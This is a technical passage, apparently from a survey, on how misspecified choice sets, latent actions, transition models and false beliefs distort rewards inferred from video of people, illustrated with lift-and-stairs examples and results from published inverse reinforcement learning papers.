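In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose this way by asking participants in an online study to pick a path around an obstacle. With one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were equally long and looked much the same. If people treated all four as separate options, 23% should have gone left, but 41% did.

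An observer who applied the Boltzmann formula to the second group would infer that the left path was better than each path on the right by about 0.7, even though the first group had slightly preferred the right. Counting similar paths as separate options reversed the inferred preference.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's weight by the number of options like it. In its simplest form,

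$$P(x)=\frac{e^{R(x)}/n(x)}{\sum_y e^{R(y)}/n(y)},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of options with the same relevant features as $x$, including $x$ itself. For options that are similar but not identical, they replace the count with a measure of similarity. In the example with two stairs codes, each has $n=2$, and the formula recovers the true difference of 1.39.

Deciding which features are relevant is difficult because they should be the ones the person cares about, which is what the observer is trying to discover. Setting off on the left or right foot probably makes no difference to the woman. But if one of two similar staircases passes a friend's desk, treating the staircases as duplicates would hide one of her reasons for choosing that one.

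### Being wrong about what someone could have done

Freedman and colleagues, who gave the peanut example, studied this kind of error more generally. In their experiments, a simulated person crosses a grid that contains lava and a goal, choosing the best route from her own list of options. A robot sees the route, assumes she chose it from a different list, and infers how much she minds lava and each step.

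The measure of harm is *regret*, the true reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong list instead of the right one. Regret can be negative because a wrong list sometimes leads to a better guess by luck. The table gives the average regret over 24 random pairs of lists of each type. "Best route" means the best route on either list.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
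|---|---|---|
| Some routes missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra routes | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows are mirror images. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This holds only on average, and an observer with one particular wrong list may still be badly misled. The robot tended to be overconfident when routes were missing and underconfident when there were extra ones.

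The severe errors happen when the person has only bad options. In one example, she had two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less of it. The robot's list of her options contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she rejected. Her route was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that she liked both lava and long walks, when in fact she disliked both. With the rejected route added to the list, the robot correctly inferred that she disliked lava, but still inferred that she liked long walks.

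The man at the bus stop is in a similar position. The observer's list of his possible actions includes a bus arriving, which he would have liked but couldn't control, and omits walking away, an option he had but never took. In every clip without a bus, he therefore seems to have turned down the better of two options.

Latent-action models can easily make both mistakes at once, because their codes tend to omit actions the person never takes and can include background events and physically impossible moves. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, this combination is the most dangerous one when the extra options are better than anything the person really had.

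They suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. This advice doesn't apply directly to latent actions, because enlarging the codebook may add duplicates and background events instead of real alternatives. A longer list is also more likely to include something attractive that the person couldn't do.

Latent actions also remove one way to detect a wrong list of actions. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect the error when the person does something that isn't on the list, and can then fall back on safe behaviour. A latent-action model infers a code for every change in the video, so the person never appears to do anything outside the list.

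Their experiments used small grids and mostly random lists, which they acknowledge are unrealistic, but they also tested one plausible human bias, a person who considers only routes that end at the goal. The best route in that grid avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so she did not consider it. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected it, and this mistake produced a regret of 0.666.

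People who plan only a few steps ahead create a similar problem. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person walks to a nearby reward without noticing another one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

Evidence also comes from real choices. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) studied households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a repair bill they would pay themselves. The standard theory of choice under risk could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if those households had chosen from a limited set of the available deductibles.

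Barseghyan and colleagues' method assumes only that each household considered some minimum number of options. It then finds the range of preferences consistent with the data, rather than a single answer. In our example, the woman can take the stairs, lift or escalator, and we know only that she considered at least two of them. If she takes the stairs, we can infer that they aren't her least favourite. This conclusion is weaker, but it doesn't depend on guessing what she noticed. The method still needs a correct list of every available option, which latent codes don't provide.

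### Does good prediction make the codes good enough?

One might object that these concerns about labels are exaggerated. On this view, if the current frame and the code together predict the next frame perfectly, they contain everything the camera recorded about what happened, so nothing that matters for inferring the person's goals could be missing.

The premise is right, but inferring a preference also requires knowing what else the person could have done and which changes she controlled. A model with one code for the stairs and a model with two can predict every frame equally well, yet the same calculation gives an inferred preference of 1.39 with the first and 0.69 with the second. In the bus example, the code that causes the error also improves the model's predictions.

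Fu and colleagues found a similar gap in their planning tests, where a plain baseline reconstructed the future best but ACT-LAM planned better. This is indirect evidence, because planning is not the same as inferring goals.

A better version of the objection concerns the prediction of behaviour instead of frames. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person's choices must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. Write $\theta^*$ for the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. They prove that

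$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ gives the person's real choice probabilities, and $\tilde\pi$ gives those that the observer's model predicts for someone with the true reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them and is zero when they match. The constant $c$ is larger when the choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. A small error in the model of behaviour therefore leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

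The theorem has two main conditions. The data must single out one reward, which they cannot do when an action has vanished. The logarithms of the choice probabilities must also be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Without the second condition, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They consider this case unlikely in practice because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In a test based on ten people playing a Moon-landing game, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of their behaviour moved closer to how they really played.

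This is good news for anyone who can improve the model of human behaviour, but the original objection still fails. The theorem concerns the error that the observer's model makes when given the *true* reward. With two codes for the stairs and the true difference of 1.39, the Boltzmann formula predicts that the woman will take the stairs on 89% of mornings, but she takes them on 80%. The observer doesn't know the true reward, so can't check for this error. With the wrong difference of 0.69, the same formula predicts exactly 80%. The model then matches both the frames and her behaviour, so nothing in the footage shows that the inferred preference is half the true one.

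## How a wrong transition model changes the inferred reward

In the stairs-and-lift examples, the woman made a single choice, but most behaviour is a series of steps, and people take many of them because of what they lead to. To infer what someone wants from a plan, an observer needs a transition function, and one who has only video must get it from a learned world model.

A latent-action world model can get physics wrong, as CLAW did when it turned water into sand. Its codes can also distort the transition function. A code that merges several actions has their average effect, weighted by how often the people in the videos took each one. A code that records chance events makes them look like something a person can choose.

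### Why the transition function matters so much

Skalse and Abate describe reward inference with two functions. The first, $g$, turns the person's true reward $R^*$ into her actual behaviour. The second, $f$, is the observer's assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and it includes a transition function. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*).$$

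The observer's assumption is robust if every $\hat R$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, under a weaker standard, if they have the same optimal policies.

Some mistakes are harmless by these standards. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong $\beta$ still gets the ranking right. That observer also gets the optimal policies right when the person isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has neither guarantee if that assumption is wrong.

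A wrong transition function is more serious, because a reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. Suppose two rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

for every state and action. Someone who maximises expected reward will behave in the same way under both, because only the averages affect her plans. Moving reward from one possible next state to another therefore changes nothing, as long as the average stays the same. But the average depends on $T$, so two rewards that have the same average under one transition function usually have different averages under another.

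Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behavioural model that is unaffected by such redistribution, $\hat R$ is no longer guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as $R^*$ when the transition function is wrong. All three standard models are unaffected by it, and almost any other natural model would be too.

### A lift that sometimes breaks down

Each morning, a woman takes either the stairs or the lift from the lobby to her office. This example has three states: the lobby, the office and being stuck in the lift. The stairs always lead to the office, and we set their reward to 0. The lift reaches the office 80% of the time and gets stuck 20% of the time. Her true reward is $+1$ for a successful ride and $-2$ for getting stuck, so the lift's expected reward is $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, she takes the lift on about 60% of mornings.

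An observer sees this behaviour but thinks that the lift works 84% of the time. Any rewards $x$ for a successful ride and $y$ for getting stuck will fit, provided that

$$0.84\,x+0.16\,y=0.4.$$

The table shows the true reward and three that the observer might infer.

| Reward | Successful ride | Getting stuck | Average if the lift works 84% of the time | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −2 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
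| Inferred, first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Inferred, second | 0.77 | −1.54 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Inferred, third | 3.6 | −16.4 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The true reward isn't among the candidates, because it would predict too many lift rides. The first two candidates still favour the lift in the real building. The third explains the woman's behaviour just as well, but a robot using it to choose her route in the real building would send her up the stairs.

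In general, the real average is $0.4-0.04(x-y)$, so the preference reverses when the gap between $x$ and $y$ exceeds 10. If the observer had overestimated the lift's reliability by only 0.1 percentage points, the gap would have to exceed 400 to reverse the preference. A reversal requires a more extreme reward when the transition function is more accurate, but it is still possible.

A possible remedy is to limit the rewards under consideration. If the observer knew that getting stuck is twice as bad as a successful ride is good, only the second candidate would remain. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for restricted sets of rewards. One common restriction, making the reward depend only on the state and action, doesn't help much, because Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy still contains freely chosen numbers $v(s)$, and the transition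 function determines how these affect the reward for each action.

The theorem also assumes that the observer and the demonstrator have the same states and actions. With latent actions, $f(\hat R)$ is a policy over codes and $g(R^*)$ is a policy over true actions. Setting them equal makes sense only if the codes and the true actions correspond one to one. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a model that splits or merges actions, because its observer has a wrong action set as well as a wrong transition function.

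The theorem requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct transition function would lead to a reward with similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work.

### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate's later results, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), were less reassuring. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, then scale what is left to the same length and compare. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the opposite order. Most pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which means that they are nearly unrelated.

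Skalse and Abate prove that, for the usual behavioural models, even a slightly wrong transition function makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is at a distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. In the lift example, the third candidate is at a distance of 1 from the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove the same limit for a wrong discount $\gamma$, which video doesn't show either.

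Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging by this measure. Someone who slightly prefers the stairs might take them on 51% of mornings, and someone who slightly prefers the lift might take the stairs on 49%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1. The measure overstates the problem because it ignores how strong a preference is, and confusing two faint preferences does little harm. Considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't avoid the result, however, because a large reward can consist mostly of parts that don't affect behaviour.

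These are worst-case results, so one badly misleading pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if inference would work well for most rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the analysis to likely rewards to exclude contrived cases.

Hong and colleagues also have a worst case, the constructed person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes. With continuous actions, the squared error in her inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible. For ordinary cases, they rely on their theorem that a small error in predicted behaviour leads to a small error in the reward. If someone plans with one transition function while the observer assumes another, they bound the error in predicted behaviour by

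$$\frac{2kR_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two transition functions, summed over next states.

The bound shrinks in proportion to $\Delta$, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor in front of $\Delta$ is 1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another makes $\Delta=0.02$, which gives a bound of 20. Yet a model that assigns all five actions equal probability never has an error above $\ln 5\approx1.6$.

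In experiments, the errors grew much more gently. Hong and colleagues simulated a person walking through a grid to a goal of unknown value, past lava and a less valuable stopping place. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but the person underestimated how often this happened. The inferred value of the goal gradually became less accurate as the person's underestimate grew worse. A Moon-landing game in which the simulated player misjudged the engines gave similar results.

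Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this analysis. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. It depends on a condition, strong log-concavity, that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined and that fails in a simple navigation problem of their own. It also measures error as the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

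These are fair criticisms of the theory, but the experiments show that a wrong transition function need not be disastrous. Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the redistribution that produces the errors in Skalse and Abate's proof could not occur.

The formula from Cao and colleagues explains how both papers can be right. Suppose the observer puts $\hat T$ into it instead of $T$ and assigns the value $\hat v(s)$ to each state. In the real world, the inferred reward then ranks policies in the same order as the true reward plus an error of

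$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat v(s').$$

The error in the inferred reward is the mistake in the transition function multiplied by the values of the next states. A small mistake has a small effect if we have good reason to keep those values within a narrow range, but without such a limit the error can be arbitrarily large. A wrong transition model is therefore much less of a problem for an observer who only has to decide which of ten objects someone is reaching for than for one who fits a large neural network as the reward.

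The reward's intended use also matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering every reward that fits the data and making the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. If that loss is too large, more data are needed. This is a sensible way to handle several plausible rewards, but its guarantee holds only if the true reward is among them. In the lift example, the true reward is excluded because the observer used the wrong transition function to decide which rewards fit.

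### Several people or several buildings

An observer who knows the transition function perfectly still can't always predict what someone will do when the transitions change. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, while another gets $-1$ for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both get the opposite rewards for the matching moves to the left, and nothing for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to move right is worth 1 on average to both people, so they behave identically. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first goes right and the second goes left.

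Watching people in more than one environment can separate such rewards. Suppose that the woman also works in a second building, where the lift succeeds only half the time. The lift is worth $0.5-1=-0.5$ to her there, and she takes it on 38% of mornings. An observer with the right transition functions now has two equations,

$$0.8\,x+0.2\,y=0.4,\qquad 0.5\,x+0.5\,y=-0.5,$$

whose only solution is the true reward, $x=1$ and $y=-2$. If the observer again mistakes 80% for 84%, the solution becomes $x\approx0.82$ and $y\approx-1.82$. With one building, the same mistake allowed an unlimited range of answers.

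The lifts in the two buildings have to differ enough in reliability. If the second lift worked 85% of the time, the same mistake would make the observer think the two lifts were almost equally reliable. The observer would then need an extreme reward, $x=2.8$ and $y=-12.2$, to explain why she uses them differently.

For rewards that depend on the state and action, Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward can be enough to identify it, apart from a constant added everywhere. The agents must be of the maximum-entropy kind and have sufficiently different transition functions or discounts. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that can be checked. Write $T^i_a$ for the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $n$ states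 and $k$ actions, the reward can be identified exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

There are $2n$ unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. The rank counts how many of them the data determine. It can be at most $2n-1$, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

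The rank is unreliable when the transition functions are estimates, because small errors can make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues therefore use $\sigma$, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the environments are from being too similar. If no transition table is off by more than $\epsilon$, the real environments meet the condition whenever

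$$\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

With four actions and discounts of 0.9, $\sigma$ must be more than about 2.5 times $\epsilon$ to show that the real environments differ enough to identify the reward. Even then, a reward calculated from the estimates can be wrong. With recorded actions, an observer can halve $\epsilon$ by collecting about four times as much data. Latent actions have no comparable rule, because the codes can stay wrong however much video there is.

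Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state is exogenous, meaning it changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The weather outside the office is an example. The woman may love or hate rain, but she can't affect it, so a reward for rain alone never changes which action is best.

We can predict how a person will get to her office without knowing whether she likes rain. Similarly, in a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent around, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the true reward no matter how many experts they observed. But after observing four experts under different wind conditions, they recovered a reward that led to the best policy under new ones. Knowing which features the reward depends on can help even more. In a model of a firm's investments, they couldn't identify the reward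 in general, but could identify it exactly once they knew it was a weighted sum of three given quantities.

All of this requires people with the same reward in different surroundings, whereas Schur's method for discovering actions needs people with different habits in the same surroundings. Footage of one person whose surroundings change could help us infer the reward, as Rolland and colleagues suggest, if her preferences stay the same. For example, the footage might show her before and after someone repairs a lift that has been unreliable for a month.

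### The world as the person imagines it

Now suppose that the observer knows exactly how reliable the lift is, but the woman doesn't. It works 80% of the time, and she thinks it works half the time. To her, the lift seems worth $-0.5$, so she takes it on only 38% of mornings. The observer looks for a reward that satisfies

$$0.8\,x+0.2\,y=-0.5.$$

Even with the restriction $y=-2x$, the observer gets $x=-1.25$ and $y=2.5$, and concludes that she dislikes successful rides and enjoys getting stuck. If the observer had used her mistaken figure of 50%, the same calculation would have given the correct reward.

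People choose actions for the results they expect, so the transition function that matters for inferring their reward is the one they plan with. A world model trained on video learns what usually happens, so even with a perfect one, an observer would infer the wrong reward for someone who is mistaken about how the world works.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer the transition function that a person has in mind. They first watch her perform several tasks with known rewards, such as landing at marked sites. For each task $i$, they fit a function $Q_i(s,a)$ for how good she thinks each action is. All the tasks share one imagined transition function $T_\phi$. They choose both to minimise

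$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\,\text{observed}}-\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big(R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big).$$

The first term is small when $\pi_i$, the Boltzmann policy for $Q_i$, makes her actions likely. The second is small when $Q_i$ matches the values that someone who believed $T_\phi$ and knew the reward $R_i$ would calculate. $V_i(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$, and $\rho$ sets how closely $Q_i$ must match those calculated values. The result is a transition function under which her mistakes would have been sensible choices.

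One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes her actions will do, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything she did. Using several tasks rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues can also limit the imagined outcomes to states that are actually reachable, which helps if the person's beliefs are roughly right.

In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a person with false beliefs when it used the real transition function. It succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred by the new method. Learning the rewards and beliefs together, without any tasks whose rewards were known, worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

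Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing the Moon-landing game. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the inferred version of the game ran more slowly than the real one. The researchers used this inferred version to build an assistant that predicted what a player expected each control press to do, then chose the control that would do that in the real game. With its help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

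This is good evidence that the inferred game captured something about how people played, but weaker evidence that they believed the game was slower, since slow reactions could produce similar mistakes. The study with real players tested assistance, while the test of reward inference used only simulated people. The imagined transition functions were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

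This method needs recorded actions and several tasks whose rewards are already known, which ordinary video rarely provides. We might reasonably assume that the woman in the lobby wants to reach her office, and use that to infer what she believes about the lift. But the same footage can't then serve as independent evidence of that goal.

### Reward inference inside learned world models

No one seems to have published a study that learns a latent-action world model from action-free video and then uses it to infer the demonstrator's reward. Olaf-World (Jiang et al.) lists three main uses of latent-action models, none of which requires inferring what the person in the video wanted: controlling interactive world models, training robot policies, and offline reinforcement learning from observations alone.

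Most of the parts needed to infer a reward from video already exist. LAPO, for example, learns a forward model and a latent action policy. In principle, one could estimate the probability of each latent action code and put it into the formula from Cao and colleagues, using the forward model as the transition function. This would give a reward for each code, but it would still be uncertain what the codes mean and which alternatives were actually available.

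The closest study seems to be *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* by Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020). They used a pretrained model of visual dynamics to learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from visual demonstrations by people. A robot then used the cost function and the model to plan its own movements in two simple object-manipulation tasks, so the model had to predict the effects of the robot's commands. Success shows that the cost function is useful to the robot, but not that it matches the person's reasons for acting.

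*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) also combines a world model with demonstrations that lack actions. Its method learns the model online, while the robot is acting, so the robot can supply the actions missing from the demonstrations.

*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns a reward from action-free expert videos without modelling the expert's actions. It learns to estimate how far apart two frames are in time, and uses this to reward an agent for making progress on a task. The agent can practise in a real environment and sometimes receives a separate signal that it has succeeded, so the learned reward only has to guide it towards success. Such a reward can work well even if it differs from what the expert cared about.

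## Inferring goals from outcomes instead of actions

The problems with latent actions may not matter if goals concern outcomes. A woman walking to the canteen wants lunch and doesn't care how her legs get her there. If her reward depends only on the states she reaches, which the video shows, an observer may not need to know her actions to infer her goal.

Even if a reward depends only on states, which is often a reasonable assumption, an observer can't infer the reward without knowing which other states the person could have reached.

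### The same lunches, three preferences

Suppose the woman cares only about where she eats and is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$. The footage shows her in the canteen on 80% of days and at her desk on 20%. The table gives three explanations of this split.

| Where she could eat | What she does | Reward of canteen minus desk |
|---|---|---|
| Both places, every day | Picks the canteen four days in five | $\ln 4\approx1.39$ |
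| Canteen closed one day in five | Eats there whenever it is open | Large and positive |
| Decorators in her office four days in five | Eats at her desk whenever she can | Large and negative |

She visits the same states equally often in all three cases. If the camera doesn't show the closed canteen or the decorators, no amount of footage will show which explanation is right.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues that state-only rewards have the advantage of depending less on the demonstrator's surroundings, and shows that its method can fit them using only a record of visited states. But the method still has to predict where someone with a given reward would go, which depends on the transition function.

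Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain where the advantage comes from. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is called *reward shaping*, and it never changes which policy is optimal, because leaving a state cancels any bonus for entering it. An observer who writes the reward as a function of state and action may attach the bonus to the action that led to $s'$. In another building, the same action may lead somewhere else, so the bonus rewards reaching the wrong state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on states, a learned reward that gives the right policy under every transition function must also depend only on states.

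They also prove a partial converse. A state-only reward that explains the behaviour in one environment gives the right policy in all of them, provided that the first environment is "decomposable". This can fail if, for example, someone alternates between home and work at every step, whatever she does. A bonus for being at home then adds the same amount to every plan, so it can't affect her choices, but it could in an environment where she can stay at home. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that the method's guarantee of recovering the true reward also requires deterministic transitions and training that reaches an exact optimum.

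The method from Fu and colleagues acts in the environment, without a transition function to start with, and compares the results with the expert's behaviour. It learns what else was possible by trying actions, which can't be done with only a video of a lobby.

### A box in the way

Final states can mislead us about a person's goals even when the video shows everything. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who moves a cracker box into a storage area, then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have moved the box only because it was in the bowl's way, but the final state would suggest that they also wanted the box in storage.

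Huang and colleagues use the path of the box to decide. Let $\xi$ be its observed path from $s$ to $q$, let $C$ be the cost of a path, and let $\xi^*$ be the cheapest path that avoids the other objects. For each possible purpose $g$, they calculate

$$P(\xi\mid g)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi)-C(\xi^*_{q\to g})\big)}{\exp\big(-C(\xi^*_{s\to g})\big)}.$$

If the box ends up both in storage and out of the way, nothing remains to be done for either purpose, so $C(\xi^*_{q\to g})=0$. The probability then depends on how much further the box travelled than it needed to.

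Suppose the person moved the box 30 cm, and each 10 cm takes one unit of effort. If storage was 28 cm away and 15 cm would have cleared the bowl's path, the extra effort is 0.2 units for storage and 1.5 units for clearing the path. If both purposes were equally likely beforehand, storage is now $e^{1.3}\approx3.7$ times as likely as clearing the path. If the two distances were swapped, clearing the path would be 3.7 times as likely as storage.

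The method was tested on videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen, drawn from a set of 96. Precision is the share of inferred conditions that belonged to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's conditions that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Whole goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Every condition achieved along the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
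| Path reasoning, without "out of the way" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Path reasoning, with "out of the way" | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

This result partly supports the reply about outcomes. The method tracks only objects, so it doesn't need the person's muscle commands or hand movements. But it does need a planner with information about which paths were possible, and a list of conditions that could be part of a goal.

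The method also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear, but people filmed in a lobby are not. It treats every movement as purposeful, so if someone accidentally knocks the box into storage with an elbow, it has to interpret this as a choice. Someone who always puts boxes away out of habit would seem to have wanted this one in storage.

### Learning what people could be trying to do

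Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, replaced actions with intentions. An intention $z$ is a reward $r_z(s)$ that depends only on the state, such as 1 for being in the office and 0 elsewhere. Their *intention-conditioned value function* estimates how often, with later visits discounted, someone who starts in $s$ and pursues $z$ will be in some state $s_+$:

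$$V(s,s_+,z)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s_+)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \text{pursuing } z\Big].$$

To learn this from video, the method takes a step from $s$ to $s'$ and checks whether it fits a given intention by calculating

$$A=r_z(s)+\gamma V(s',z,z)-V(s,z,z),$$

where $V(s,z,z)$ is the estimated value of $s$ for someone pursuing $z$. If $A$ is positive, the step made $z$ easier to achieve than expected, and it gets a weight of $\alpha$ in training. Otherwise it gets the smaller weight $1-\alpha$.

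The method assumes that someone with an intention pursues it optimally, but it doesn't assume that the people in the video had any particular intention. In the experiments, each intention is to reach a state picked from the recordings. For example, a detour past a friend's desk is evidence that the person wanted to reach the desk rather than the office. If everyone in the footage habitually takes the stairs, the method learns nothing about how useful the lift would have been.

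Accidents are harder to handle because the method learns from one outcome of each step, not the average over possible outcomes. Suppose everyone in the lobby footage takes a lift that works 80% of the time. With $\alpha=0.9$, successful rides count nine times as much as breakdowns, so the method values the lobby as if the lift worked 97% of the time. It also treats getting stuck as a good step for someone who wants to be stuck. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the method is optimistic in random environments, though this caused them little trouble in practice.

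The method prepared a network for later reinforcement learning, which still needed actions and rewards. In one large simulated maze, a four-legged robot succeeded 32% of the time with this preparation and 18% without it. When the whole video dataset came with actions and rewards, it succeeded 42% of the time. Training on about 90 minutes of YouTube video per game also improved play in three of four Atari games. None of these tests measured what the people in the videos wanted. One could search for the intentions that best fit a clip, but only among those the designer had listed.

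### Rewarding whatever looks typical

VIPER, the method in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023), trains a model to predict expert video. It then rewards an agent for producing frames that the model finds likely:

$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}).$$

Using the log-probability of the next frame as a reward assumes that whatever the experts usually do is worth doing. If each action has a single visible outcome, the probability of the next frame is the probability of the action, so the reward is $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. This is one of the rewards allowed by Cao and colleagues' formula, with $\alpha=1$ and the free values $v(s)$ all set to zero. It explains the behaviour perfectly, but only by treating the person's habits as her preferences. If a woman takes the stairs on nine mornings in ten, her reward for the stairs is 2.2 higher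 than for the lift, and that difference stays the same if somebody installs a faster lift.

VIPER penalises accidents because they are rare. This is usually right, but it also penalises clever shortcuts for being rare and rewards detours that most experts take.

VIPER trained agents that came close to the experts on 15 simulated control tasks, and it also worked well on seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks. Its failures are more informative about goals. The experts in the Pong videos never conceded a point, so once the opponent scored, the scoreboard was unfamiliar to the model and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard helped. In the robot-arm videos, consecutive frames were so similar that the model assigned a high probability to standing still, and the agent rarely moved until Escontrela and colleagues used only every fourth frame. They also warn that if the demonstrations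 or the environment are noisy, the agent may prefer situations that are easy to predict. In the lobby example, such an agent could end up in a quiet corner away from the couriers.

### Rewarding progress

*TimeRewarder* uses the order of the frames instead. For frames $u$ and $v$ in an expert video of $T$ frames, the model learns to predict

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

Training includes pairs of frames in reverse order, so the model can give negative values to movements that look like a step backwards. An agent's reward for each step is the predicted distance between its last two frames.

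The justification assumes that the expert is optimal, transitions are deterministic, every step before the goal has a reward of −1, and the last frame shows the goal. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps left, so time measures progress exactly.

Agents given a success signal and 100 expert videos per task learned nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks almost perfectly within 200,000 steps. They also did better on nine tasks than agents trained with the simulator's hand-designed reward. For three tasks, combining 20 videos of people with a single video of the simulated robot worked much better than using either alone.

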